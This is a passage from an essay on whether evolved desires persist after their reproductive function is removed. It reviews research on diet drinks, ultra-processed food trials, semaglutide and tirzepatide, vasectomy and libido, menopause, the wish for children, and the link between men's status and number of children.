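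Hunger is a weak example of a drive that has outlived its use, because even when it no longer leads to children, it still serves nearly every other end a person has. The end-withdrawal test is also not very informative here, since someone who gives up all hope of having children and keeps eating may want food for its own sake or may simply want to stay alive. A better test would break the link between eating and survival while leaving the appetite in place.

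Sweeteners without calories separate one pleasure of eating from the energy that usually came with it. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a fairly good sign of sugar, and so of energy. Diet cola tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, and people who drink it generally know this, since that is usually why they chose it. They like the sweetness anyway, just as the liking for food survived correct beliefs in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. This closely resembles contraception, because the drinker keeps the pleasure and deliberately avoids the effect for which selection favoured it. But she gives up nothing she wanted, since she would rather not have the calories. The case therefore shows that liking sweet things does not depend on believing that they contain energy, but it doesn't show what people do after losing an end that they held.

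### Eating more than the body needs

Overeating breaks the same link in another way. The food does supply energy, but the body doesn't need it at the time, and the surplus may eventually do harm.

Kevin Hall and colleagues reported the best-known controlled experiment on this in 2019. Ten men and ten women of stable weight lived for 28 days in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They ate ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the two diets for calories on offer, energy density (counting drinks), macronutrients, fibre, sugar and sodium, as *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* explains, and the participants rated the diets equally pleasant and familiar. They still ate about 500 kilocalories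 a day more on the ultra-processed diet, roughly a fifth of what an adult needs. They gained about 0.9 kg on it, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*.

A later analysis of their choices, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that meals on the unprocessed diet weighed 57 per cent more but contained less energy, about 719 kilocalories compared with 830, because people chose large amounts of fruit and vegetables.

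Later trials have had more mixed results. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults in England followed a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, and both diets met national advice on healthy eating. They lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men food to eat at home, for three weeks on each kind of diet, and found no significant difference in energy intake. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* points out that this trial had no objective check on whether the men kept to the diets.

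Other researchers have compared ultra-processed diets with one another to find out which properties matter. For *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 healthy young adults spent 54 hours at a time in a sealed room that measured their energy use. They ate 196 kilocalories a day less when the food was 30 per cent protein than when it was 13 per cent. They still consumed more energy than they used on both diets, by 18 per cent on the higher-protein diet and 32 per cent on the lower-protein one. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two ultra-processed diets that people eat at different speeds, and found that speed continued to affect intake over two weeks.

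### A mismatch, but with what?

The usual evolutionary explanation of overeating is mismatch. Al-Shawaf thinks that severe food shortages were probably more common among hunter-gatherer ancestors than they are in industrial countries now. An animal that stopped eating once it had enough for the day would have had little to live on in the next shortage, so selection favoured an appetite somewhat larger than the animal's immediate need. People in industrial countries still have that appetite, but food is plentiful and the shortages no longer come.

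The main objection is that this predicts too much overeating. If people had evolved to eat whatever they could get, almost everyone with a full refrigerator would grow steadily fatter, but many people stay at about the same weight for years without counting calories. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* also found, from the meals in Hall's trial, that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich food and don't just fill their stomachs.

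Hall's result also counts against the popular version of the explanation, that people can't resist sugar and fat because these were once scarce. His two diets offered the same amounts of sugar and fat, and people liked the diets equally but overate on only one.

A narrower version of the mismatch explanation may still be right. People may judge how much energy a meal contains partly from its bulk, its protein and the time it takes to chew, and these cues may have been more reliable before manufactured food that is soft and quick to eat. The experiments on protein and eating speed could have contradicted this idea, but their results fit it. They can't show that the cues were reliable in the Pleistocene, so Hughes's objection that past advantages can't be measured still has some force. The idea also doesn't explain why people who shop in the same supermarket differ so much in weight.

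### Turning appetite down

Until recently, people who wanted to eat less mostly had to resist their appetite. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, which most people inject weekly, weaken the appetite itself. Both imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone.

Tirzepatide's early effects on appetite are large. Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, assigned 114 adults to tirzepatide, an older drug called liraglutide or a placebo for six weeks, and let them eat as much lunch as they wanted. The tirzepatide group ate about 926 kilocalories at lunch before treatment. By the third week, their intake had fallen by 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group's, and by the sixth week, by 686 more. They were also less tempted by the sight and smell of food, and reported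 less hunger and fewer cravings for sweets, starches and fatty food, but not for fruit and vegetables.

Their scores for deliberate restraint, on the other hand, did not rise significantly more than the placebo group's. As far as a questionnaire can tell, they ate less mainly because they wanted less, and not because they were trying harder. Nausea was a common side effect and could have put some of them off their lunch, but few reported it on the days of the tests. (Several of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide.)

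Semaglutide may reduce how much people eat for longer than it reduces how hungry they feel. Penn Medicine's *Semaglutide sustains lower calorie intake for more than a year* (2026) describes a 60-week trial with 120 adults. At week 20, people on semaglutide felt less hungry and thought less about food than people on the placebo. By weeks 40 and 60, most of these differences were no longer statistically significant, but the semaglutide group still ate much less at a test lunch. HealthDay (2026) reports that the group's intake had fallen by 292, 240 and 270 kilocalories more than the placebo group's at weeks 20, 40 and 60.

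The drug may still have been reducing hunger. The people taking it had lost 15.1 per cent of their weight, against 3.4 per cent in the placebo group. Losing that much weight normally makes people hungrier, yet they felt no hungrier than the placebo group. Interviews with 31 patients in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* fit the same pattern. Those early in treatment all described less hunger or none, and those who had taken the drugs for longer said that their hunger had begun to return.

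Many patients say that the drugs reduce "food noise", their name for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. In *Food Noise in Obesity*, Ortiz-Martínez (2026) finds the evidence on food noise weaker than the evidence on appetite. In the main survey, of 550 people taking semaglutide, the median score fell from 13 to 6 on a scale that runs to 20, and the share who thought about food constantly fell from 62 to 16 per cent. But participants rated their pre-treatment food noise from memory, and there was no comparison group. Penn Medicine reports on one patient with electrodes in a brain region involved in reward. She had no preoccupation with food when she reached her full dose of tirzepatide, but the preoccupation was severe again about five months later.

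### What comes back

Most people who stop taking the drugs regain weight. The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-MAINTAIN* (2026) summarises a trial in which 378 people who had lost weight on tirzepatide either stayed on a high dose, moved to a low one or switched to a placebo without knowing it. Within a year, 67 per cent of the placebo group had regained at least half of the weight they had lost, compared with 25 per cent on the low dose and 8 per cent on the high one. All three groups received advice on diet and exercise throughout.

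*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of older and newer drugs. People who stopped taking semaglutide or tirzepatide regained about 0.8 kg a month and were projected to return to their starting weight in a year and a half, though only one of the 37 studies followed people for more than a year after they stopped. Another analysis, reported in *Miracle and/or Minefield?*, projects that the regain will level off at about three quarters of the lost weight.

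Appetite very probably returns too, but researchers have measured it much less often than weight. *Orforglipron for maintenance of body weight reduction* (Aronne, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people who had finished a course of semaglutide received either a pill that acts on the same receptor or a placebo. Four of the 66 people on the placebo reported increased appetite as an adverse event, compared with one of the 105 on the pill. These are too few reports to conclude much from, and people may not think to report appetite. Weight regain is only indirect evidence. A lighter body needs less energy, so someone could regain some weight by eating what she used to eat, without feeling any hungrier than before. Ortiz-Martínez notes that the withdrawal trials did not measure food noise with a validated questionnaire, so nobody knows whether it comes back.

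West and colleagues also found that people regain weight faster after stopping drugs than after ending programmes of diet and exercise, even allowing for how much they had lost. One possible reason is that dieters practise resisting their appetite, while people on the drugs get less of this practice because their appetite is weaker. The comparison across studies can't confirm this.

### A want that its owner does not protect

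A person on semaglutide may want a slice of cake for its own sake, because it looks delicious, rather than as a means to health or survival. In the terms used so far, eating the cake is a final end for her at that moment. But she also injects herself every week to reduce such wants, knowing she will enjoy fewer slices of cake as a result.

One could reply that she is making an ordinary trade, since people give up things they value for things they value more. A woman who cares about her knees and her heart can accept a duller dinner without thinking it worthless. For some patients this is probably the full explanation, but others describe the loss of hunger itself as a relief. In *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity*, a study of people whose weight gain comes from damage to the hypothalamus, one patient said, "I was never full before, but now I am." Such people are glad to be rid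 of the hunger, so they don't seem to be sacrificing one good thing for another.

The people in these trials volunteered for treatment because of their weight, so they are not typical eaters. Someone who enjoys food and has no trouble with it might refuse the same injection. Even among patients, the aim is usually to reduce appetite, not eliminate it. *Miracle and/or Minefield?* reports estimates that between 46 and 65 per cent of patients stop treatment within a year. They typically stop because of cost, supply or side effects, so the figure is poor evidence that they wanted their hunger back.

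People's willingness to give up their appetite is less puzzling if one considers that hungry people want food now, or soon. They don't usually want to eat as much as possible over a lifetime, or to go on being people who want food, so a treatment that will make them less hungry next month does not conflict with what they want today. Hunger can make a person want food strongly, and for its own sake, without giving her any reason to make sure that she will be hungry again. Someone who planned to eat at every famous restaurant in Lyon, by contrast, would have a reason to keep her appetite until she had finished. Whether agents in general protect their final ends from change is a further question.

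## Sexual desire when conception is prevented

Sex is a better test than food because nobody needs sex to stay alive. Someone who stops having sex keeps her health, her job and her friends, although she may lose some closeness with a partner. If people still want sex when it can't lead to children, the need to survive doesn't explain that desire.

Contraception has separated sex from having children for a very large number of people. In *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, UN DESA, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, estimates that more than 886 million women use a modern method or have a partner who does, 78 million more than in 2015. Modern methods include condoms, the pill, implants and sterilisation, but not withdrawal or the rhythm method. UN DESA (2025) puts the total for 1994 at 552 million. Of the women of reproductive age who want to avoid pregnancy, 77.2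 per cent now use a modern method.

These numbers show that people go on having sex, but not whether they want it as much as they otherwise would. Most contraceptive methods are poor tests of that, because a condom can interrupt arousal, the pill changes a woman's hormones, and many people who use either expect to want children in a few years. A better test needs a method that rules out conception more or less permanently without affecting the hormones that support desire, and a user who knows that conception is ruled out. Vasectomy comes closest to meeting these conditions.

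### Men who know they cannot father a child

In a vasectomy, a surgeon cuts or seals the tubes that carry sperm from the testicles. The testicles keep releasing testosterone into the blood, and the man still ejaculates, because sperm make up only a small part of semen. He knows that sex is now very unlikely to lead to a child, since that is why he had the operation.

*Relationship between Vasectomy and Sexual Frequency* (Guo, Lamberts and Eisenberg, 2015) used national survey data on 5,838 American men, 353 of whom had had a vasectomy. The survey asked each man whether he had had a vasectomy or any other operation that left him unable to father a child (Ma, 2016, *Does vasectomy affect sexual function?*). Men with vasectomies had sex 5.9 times a month on average, and the others 4.9 times. When Guo and colleagues adjusted for age, race, schooling, income, health, weight for height, marital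 status and children, men with vasectomies still had 81 per cent higher odds of having sex at least once a week.

The 81 per cent is a difference in odds, not in how much sex the men had. If half of the other men had sex every week, it would mean that 64 per cent of the men with vasectomies did. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 201 per cent, which would put the share in this example between 51 and 75 per cent. Women in the survey reported a smaller difference, having sex 6.3 times a month if their partner had had a vasectomy and 6.0 times if he had not. The study is weak evidence that men have more sex after a vasectomy, but fairly good evidence that they don't have much less.

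How often a man has sex also depends on his partner, so it is an imperfect measure of how much he wants it. *A systematic review evaluating the effects of vasectomy* (Helm, Pipinos and colleagues, 2025) found 13 papers, covering 2,611 men, that examined desire itself. Three reported an improvement and the other ten reported no change. In four of the studies, men completed a standard questionnaire before and after the operation, and their average score for desire rose from 7.9 to 8.3 out of 10. Helm and colleagues advise caution about such improvements because no known bodily mechanism would produce them.

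*The effect of vasectomy on the sexual life of couples* (Mohamad Al-Ali, Shamloul and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 76 couples before and after the man's operation. The men's average desire score was 8.1 both times.

Two analyses of a health study in Bavaria cover a longer period. *Associations of vasectomy with sexual dysfunctions and the sex life* (2025) reports on 5,425 heterosexual men aged about fifty, of whom 679 had had a vasectomy, on average 8.6 years earlier. Low libido affected 4.7 per cent of the men with vasectomies and 7.1 per cent of the rest. *Various dimensions of sexual self‐concept in middle‐aged men after vasectomy* (Schmalbrock, Nöckel and colleagues, 2026) compares 570 men who had had the operation with 570 matched men who had not. In the vasectomy group, 57.0 per cent would have liked more sex than they had had in the past three months, and one man would have liked less.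 In the other group, 61.1 per cent would have liked more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sex was important to 75.1 per cent of the men with vasectomies and to 68.6 per cent of the others.

### Who chooses a vasectomy

Men who have vasectomies differ from other men in ways that affect how much sex they have. The CDC's *Vasectomy in Men Ages 18–49 in the United States, 2022–2023* found a vasectomy rate of 13.1 per cent among men who had ever married, compared with 0.3 per cent among men who had never married and did not live with a partner. Rates were also higher among men with higher incomes and more education. A man who seldom has sex has little reason to have the operation, so men who want a lot of sex may be more likely to choose it. Schmalbrock and colleagues matched their groups on relationship length and whether the men had children, but had no information on their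 sex lives before the operation.

After a vasectomy, a couple can also stop worrying about pregnancy, and the woman can stop using hormonal contraception. Before the vasectomies, the couples in Mohamad Al-Ali and colleagues' study had most often used the pill. Afterwards the women's scores improved for desire, arousal, orgasm, lubrication and satisfaction, and coming off the pill may explain part of this. Other results for women are mixed. Of the three papers on women's desire in Helm and colleagues' review, one found an improvement, one no change and one a decline.

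The evidence has other weaknesses. Helm and colleagues rated half of their twenty studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. In their checklist, they credited none of the studies with identifying confounding factors, which is unfair to Guo and colleagues, who adjusted for eight.

These problems make it hard to believe that a vasectomy increases desire. In a survey, they could also conceal a fall, because men who started with unusually strong desire might lose some of it and still want sex more than other men. The studies that tested the same men before and after don't have this problem, but relief from worry could still hide a loss of desire. If a man had enjoyed sex partly because it might make him a father, losing that attraction might lower his desire by about as much as the relief raised it. The two effects are unlikely to have cancelled out in study after study, but a small loss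 could have gone unnoticed.

The main limitation for the end-withdrawal test is that most of these men had stopped wanting to conceive before the operation. The CDC's *Key Statistics from the National Survey of Family Growth* gives the main reasons for recent vasectomies, as women reported them in 2011–2015. About 40 per cent said they had all the children they wanted, and 38 per cent said their partner did. These couples were already trying to avoid conception, so the operation removed the selected function of the man's desire but not an end that he held. His continued desire therefore doesn't show that a means can survive the withdrawal of its end.

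Vasectomies do prevent some men from having children they want. *Vasectomy demographics and postvasectomy desire for future children* (2013) estimates that 19.6 per cent of American men with vasectomies want children in the future, while only 2.0 per cent have had the operation reversed. Some of the men who want children have probably changed their minds or met someone new. If they are as interested in sex as men who want no more children, that would be better evidence about what happens to desire when sex can no longer lead to something a person wants. The survey behind the estimate, which Guo and colleagues also used, asks how often people have sex, so researchers could at least compare the two groups' sexual activity.

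### Changing the hormones instead

Vasectomy is sometimes confused with castration, which also prevents a man from fathering children but removes most of his testosterone. *Controversies in the management of advanced prostate cancer*, a 1999 review, reports that surgical castration lowers testosterone by around 90 per cent. It lists loss of libido, impotence and hot flushes among the disadvantages, and says they occur in around 60 per cent of men.

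Doctors now usually treat advanced prostate cancer with drugs that have a similar effect. The most common ones overstimulate receptors in the pituitary gland until it stops responding, so the testicles no longer receive the signal to make testosterone. Testosterone in the blood falls by up to 97 per cent, according to *The role of testosterone, the androgen receptor, and hypothalamic-pituitary–gonadal axis in depression*. *Psychological Involvement in the Journey of a Patient with Localized Prostate Cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which such treatment made men five to six times as likely to have reduced libido.

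Men with prostate cancer are mostly older than men who choose vasectomies, and they are ill and often tired from the treatment. Low testosterone may therefore not explain all of their loss of desire. But men have no comparable loss of desire after a vasectomy.

After a vasectomy, a man knows that sex won't give him children, but he wants it about as much as before. Hormone treatment often takes away a seventy-year-old man's desire, even though he may not have thought about fathering a child for decades. Desire therefore seems to depend on the mechanism that produces it, not on whether sex can still lead to conception.

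The desire to catch a train responds to the news that the train has been cancelled, but sexual desire seems to respond very little to the news that conception is impossible. The loss of sexual desire after castration would not be enough to show this difference, because any desire depends on the brain, and a large enough change to the brain could also make someone stop wanting to catch a train.

Hormonal contraception makes conception very unlikely, but it also changes women's hormones. *The Potential of Hormonal Contraception to Influence Female Sexuality* explains that the combined pill reduces the ovaries' production of testosterone and raises the level of a protein that binds it, which leaves less of it free in the blood. It is not certain how much women's desire depends on testosterone, and the pill's average effect on desire is small at most. *Hormonal Contraceptives, Female Sexual Dysfunction,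 and Managing Strategies* cites a review of 36 studies with more than 13,000 women that found no significant change in desire on the combined pill. In a Swedish trial, 340 women took either a common pill or a placebo for three months without knowing which. Those on the pill scored somewhat lower for desire, arousal and pleasure, but had satisfying sex about as often. A woman who loses interest in sex on the pill might therefore be reacting to its hormones, so the change would not show that she had wanted sex in order to conceive.

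### After menopause

Menopause ends a woman's chance of conceiving naturally, whether or not she wanted more children. It is a less clean test than vasectomy of whether desire persists without fertility, because oestrogen falls sharply at about the same time, which can make sex uncomfortable. Women past menopause are also older, and more of them are ill or widowed.

Many women still have sex after menopause. In 2007, Stacy Lindau and colleagues published a survey of 3,005 Americans aged 57 to 85, an age range in which nearly all women are past menopause. About 62 per cent of the women aged 57 to 64 had been sexually active in the past year, but only about 17 per cent of those aged 75 to 85. Among sexually active women across the survey's age range, 43 per cent reported low desire as a problem.

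Desire often weakens in later life, but these figures can't separate the effect of losing fertility from the effects of hormones, health and having no partner. They do rule out the idea that women generally stop wanting sex once they can't conceive. The gradual decline through women's sixties and seventies also looks more like a result of ageing and circumstances than a response to the end of fertility, which for most women comes in their early fifties.

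Menopause is also much older than modern contraception, so human desire evolved under conditions that included a long infertile period of life. Selection might have favoured desire in older women for reasons other than conception, for example if sex kept couples together while they helped to raise children and grandchildren. Or there may have been little selection against desire that did older women no harm. The survey can't show which explanation is correct.

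### Wanting a child

Some people want children badly. Some couples spend years and much of their savings on in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory, and they would have no reason to do this if sex were all they wanted. According to a popular version of the evolutionary story, people inherited a liking for sex but no separate wish for children, because sex used to produce babies anyway and such a wish would have made no difference. That version fits a woman of forty who has never wanted a child, but it doesn't explain why these couples seek treatment.

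In *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, the psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase (2012) studied "baby fever", the popular name for a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby. Researchers disagree about what it is. Some see no need for anything beyond the sex drive and the instinct to look after a child. Others think people learn from society that they ought to want children, or that seeing a cute baby arouses a general urge to nurture. The Brases' evolutionary view is that baby fever is an emotional signal that this might be a good time to have a child.

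In a study summarized by GoodTherapy, the desire for a baby was distinct from the desire for sex in both men and women, and was more evident in women. The study's 24-item *Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS)* measures several kinds of attitude separately, since people can be drawn to babies and also dread the crying or the loss of freedom. Gary Brase, one of the researchers, told Live Science that women feel the desire for a baby less often as they get older and have children, while men tend to feel it more often as they age.

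Finnish surveys have found something similar. The blog post *Baby Fever* describes a survey of 1,560 Finns in which more than two-thirds of women in their twenties had felt a strong wish for a child, compared with fewer than half of the men. *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues, 2011) reports that both sexes had felt an intense longing for a child of their own. About a third of the men said they first felt it only when they were trying to have a child, so it can't have been what made them start trying. The paper suggests that the longing may help men keep trying and prepare for fatherhood.

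These studies show that people can distinguish a wish for a child from a wish for sex, but not that selection favoured the wish for a child separately. That wish might come from a general tenderness towards babies, or from growing up among people who expect to become parents. Questionnaires about feelings can't easily separate these possibilities, because a person can long for a baby without knowing what caused the longing.

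Before modern contraception, a separate wish for children could still have affected how many children people had, and selection could have acted on it. People had some control over births through abstinence, withdrawal and longer breastfeeding, and a person who wanted another child could do less of all three. The wish would have mattered less than it does now, because a couple who wanted sex and had no reliable contraception would probably have had children anyway.

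Attachment to a child after birth is another separate motivation, and it doesn't depend on having wanted a baby beforehand. Many parents come to love a child they did not plan, and adoptive parents become attached to children who don't carry their genes. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups, but begins to look after them when her hormones change around the time she has her own. An animal could leave plenty of descendants by wanting sex and then caring for the young that followed, without wanting them in advance. Humans seem to have both of those motivations, and many also want a child before they have one.

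Evolution therefore gave people a desire for children as well as a liking for sex, even if that desire is a by-product of something else. The desire is directly about children, though not about genetic fitness. Someone who longs for a baby and learns she can't have one has lost an end she held, unlike someone who simply enjoys sex on the pill.

### Adults who want no children

Not everyone wants children. Surveys have to distinguish people who don't want them from people who do but haven't met the right partner, can't afford them or are infertile. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47 per cent of childless Americans under fifty said they were unlikely to have children, up from 37 per cent in 2018. Among those who thought it unlikely in 2023, 57 per cent gave simply not wanting children as a major reason. That is about 27 per cent of all the childless adults under fifty in the survey, although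 some may change their minds. A study by Kateryna Golovina and colleagues, most at Finnish institutions, also found that more people than before wanted to stay childless (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2023).

The vasectomy studies mostly describe people who wanted children, had them and then stopped, and include few who want none. In the United States, 2.0 per cent of men without biological children have had the operation, compared with 18.1 per cent of those with two or more. About nine in ten of the Bavarian men with vasectomies were fathers. Researchers would have to study people like the woman of forty separately to find out whether their desire is any different.

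It is not surprising that some people don't want children. For most of history, people who wanted sex but not children were likely to have children anyway and become attached to them, so selection against them would have been weak. Not wanting children matters much more now that reliable contraception lets people have sex without having them. Whether this is already changing who leaves descendants is a question about populations over generations, separate from what any individual wants.

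## Status seeking that no longer reliably brings more children

The woman of forty also cares what her colleagues think of her work. Their good opinion won't give her children, and she doesn't want it to, but it may bring her a promotion, useful friends and help when she is ill. This makes the wish for status harder to interpret than the desire for sex, because status could stop bringing more children and still be worth having for other reasons.

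People can gain rank by dominance or by prestige, a distinction that *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* takes from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. Dominance is influence gained through fear, for example by threatening to hurt people or to withhold something they need. A foreman has dominance if his workers obey him because he can sack them. Prestige is influence that people freely grant to someone with skill or knowledge because they want to stay close enough to learn from him, as when everyone brings the difficult jobs to an old welder. Many social animals have dominance hierarchies, but Henrich and Gil-White argued that only humans have prestige, because only humans rely so heavily on learning from one another.

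The main review of the desire for status, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), covers only prestige. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. By this definition, a rich man can have low status. In one university research group, status depended mainly on technical skill and was unrelated to income. But most research on status and children measures income, education or land, because these are easier to record than respect.

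### Respect as an end

Anderson and colleagues set four conditions for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being, not just passing mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour. It must not derive from some other motive, and it must appear in both sexes and across cultures, ages and personalities. They said their view would suffer badly if people could gain or lose status without caring, or if status stopped predicting well-being once researchers allowed for how well liked people were.

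Strong evidence links status to well-being. In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people one standard deviation higher in status scored almost half a standard deviation higher on well-being. Business students became happier if they gained status when they moved from their course to a job, and less happy if they lost it. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected had higher well-being in every region, whether or not they also felt accepted.

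None of this shows that people want respect for its own sake, because respected people get better jobs and more help, and that alone could make them happier. The condition that the motive must not derive from another one is more relevant, but Anderson and colleagues tested it against only the need to belong. They found that people boast about their abilities and avoid asking for help, even though boasting tends not to make them better liked and asking for help can. So people don't seek status only to be liked, but they might still seek it for money, safety or sexual partners.

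A better test is whether people will give up something useful for status. Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a pay rise for a more impressive job title, though a title can lead to a better-paid job later. Applause has fewer uses, but Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in five countries gave up money for it, in amounts that varied by country. They also cite an analysis of 208 stress studies, in which tasks that other people could judge raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without an audience. The judges were often strangers, whose opinion would make little difference to the participants afterwards.

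People thus seem to want respect even when it is of little use to them. They may have learned to want it from other occasions when it was useful, as the old saver learned to save. The experiments can't show whether someone would want respect if it had never brought her anything.

### Higher-status men in non-industrial societies

To judge whether status has lost its link with reproduction, we need to know how strong the link was. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and reproductive success by the number of surviving children and several things that contribute to it, such as the number of wives.

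The overall correlation was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). For surviving children alone, it was about 0.30 in societies where some men had several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. At 0.30, a man in the upper half of his society for status has roughly a 60 per cent chance of being in the upper half for surviving children. Among other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80.

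Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the correlation between men's status and reproduction was 0.18 among foragers and also 0.18 among farmers with ploughs or similar technology. It varied little with the kind of status, and was about as strong for hunting skill as for wealth. These results count against the idea they were testing, that status mattered little until farming made some men much richer than others. If that idea were right, the wish for status would have had little effect on reproduction for most of human history.

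These figures are compatible with selection for a wish for status, but they measure how much status men had, not how much they wanted. Selection could favour the wish only if men who wanted status more were also more likely to get it, which is plausible, but the 288 results don't test it. Some of the correlation may also come from children raising a man's status, since a man with many grown sons has more allies. All the results concern men, and von Rueden and Jaeggi call women's status an open field of research, so there is less evidence for the evolutionary explanation of how the woman of forty feels about her colleagues than for the explanation of how her male colleagues feel.

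### Vining's challenge

The pattern seemed to disappear in rich countries. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that wealthier and more successful people in modern urban societies had fewer children than others. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining pointed out that sociobiologists cited this group most often. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, recounts that Vining also looked at men in *Who's Who*, men on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, and prominent men in Japan, and found that they had no more children than the average for their birth cohort.

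Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. It was a problem for anyone who expected, as Irons had, that culturally successful people would have more children, but less so for Symons, who thought that an adaptation need not increase reproduction today. However, Symons's answer could fit almost any result. A more convincing defence would show that status still leads to whatever used to produce children, and that something new now keeps it from doing so.

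### Counting the children men might have had

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tried to show this by surveying men in Quebec about their social position, children and sex lives. According to Kanazawa, Pérusse found the 433 men through acquaintances of students at two universities, and all were white French speakers whose families had been in Quebec for at least two generations.

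From each man's answers Pérusse estimated how many conceptions he would have caused without contraception. Suppose that each act of sex has a probability *p* of leading to conception, and that a man has sex *P* times with a certain partner. The chance that none of these acts leads to conception is (1 − *p*)^*P*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 minus that. Adding this up over all *n* of his partners in a given period gives his number of potential conceptions:

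NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*Pᵢ*], for *i* = 1 to *n*.

A woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again, so further sex with the same partner adds less and less to a man's score. In a commentary on the article, Jeffry Simpson gave examples that imply a *p* of about 3 per cent. A man who has sex 50 times with one partner scores 0.78, and if he has sex with her 200 times he scores 0.998. If he divides the 200 times equally among four partners, he scores 3.13. A faithful husband can never score more than one, because the measure depends much more on how many partners a man has than on how much sex he has.

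Status had no correlation with the number of children the men had (0.00, allowing for age). Its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16, and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse reported that status accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility. He concluded that high-status men would still have considerably more children without contraception and monogamy.

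The 62 per cent figure presumably comes from one of the subgroups into which Pérusse divided the men by age and marital status, because a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. Kanazawa notes that some of Pérusse's analyses used as few as 8 or 14 men. With 14 men, an estimate of 62 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 87 per cent. The highest of many such estimates is also likely to be too high, because chance partly determines which subgroup has the highest estimate.

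Pérusse described his sample as representative, but his critics disagreed. Kanazawa, citing commentaries by Fred Bookstein, Ulrich Mueller and Douglas Wahlsten, lists objections to the recruitment method, the small numbers and the use of simple correlations that leave out other possible causes. Mueller made a more basic complaint in his title, "There is no substitute for victory". Selection acts on the children people have, since potential children don't inherit anything.

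The formula also estimates conceptions from the sex lives the men had with contraception available, but many of them would have had different sex lives without it. A woman who risked pregnancy with every new partner would have good reason to be choosier, and a man who might have to support the child would have some reason too. The number of potential conceptions is therefore a poor estimate of how many children the men would have had.

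Pérusse had not recorded the women's own status, which might have affected the results. In his reply, he argued that it might have had little to do with the men's status. High-status men had so many more partners, he reasoned, that they must often have chosen women of lower status than themselves, as men commonly do in polygynous societies. This inference is reasonable if the correlation is as strong as he thought.

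Kanazawa repeated the comparison with a representative American survey, using income as the measure of status. Richer men had slightly fewer children than poorer men, but they had more sexual partners and had sex more often. The differences in partners were much smaller than Pérusse's most striking figures. Among unmarried men, one standard deviation more income was associated with only 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years, and among unmarried women income was not associated with the number of partners.

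Kanazawa's and Pérusse's results suggest that status still helps men find partners, though not very much, and that contraception keeps having more partners from leading to more children. This is simpler than Kanazawa's own explanation. He thinks men keep seeking status because their brains have difficulty comprehending contraception, but that isn't needed to explain the results, since men who have had vasectomies understand contraception very well and still want sex.

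### Income, education and childlessness

Later studies found that richer men do have more children. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, objected that some earlier work included people who might still have had children later, and often confused wealth with education. They used a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of March 1958, and counted the children each person had by age 46.

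Men with higher incomes had more children (standardised effect +0.10), and women with higher incomes had fewer (−0.18). People with degrees had fewer children than the least educated people of the same sex, by 0.09 for men and 0.22 for women. Measuring status by occupation combines income and education, so in men the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation between status and number of children.

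Richer men had more children almost entirely because fewer of them were childless. A man who earned about 2.7 times as much as another with the same education had 57 per cent lower odds of having no children. Among fathers, income made no significant difference to how many children they had. Among men who had married, richer men did not marry more times. Poorer men were much more likely never to marry, and Nettle and Pollet think this is probably because women prefer men with resources. They can't rule out that fathers seek better-paid work because they have children.

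For women, it is more likely that having children lowers income than that high income leads to fewer children, because mothers often work part-time or leave education early. Women with low earnings may also have well-paid husbands. The negative link between women's income and number of children therefore doesn't show that success makes women want fewer children.

Nettle and Pollet compared the British result for men with others:

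| Men studied | Measure of wealth | Standardised effect on number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Kipsigis farmers, Kenya | land | 0.68 |
| Mukogodo herders, Kenya | livestock | 0.58 |
| Norwegian farmers, 1700–1900 | farm resources | 0.32 |
| English men who left wills, 1540–1850 | assets | 0.18 |
| Sweden, recent | income | 0.17 |
| United States, recent | income | 0.12 |
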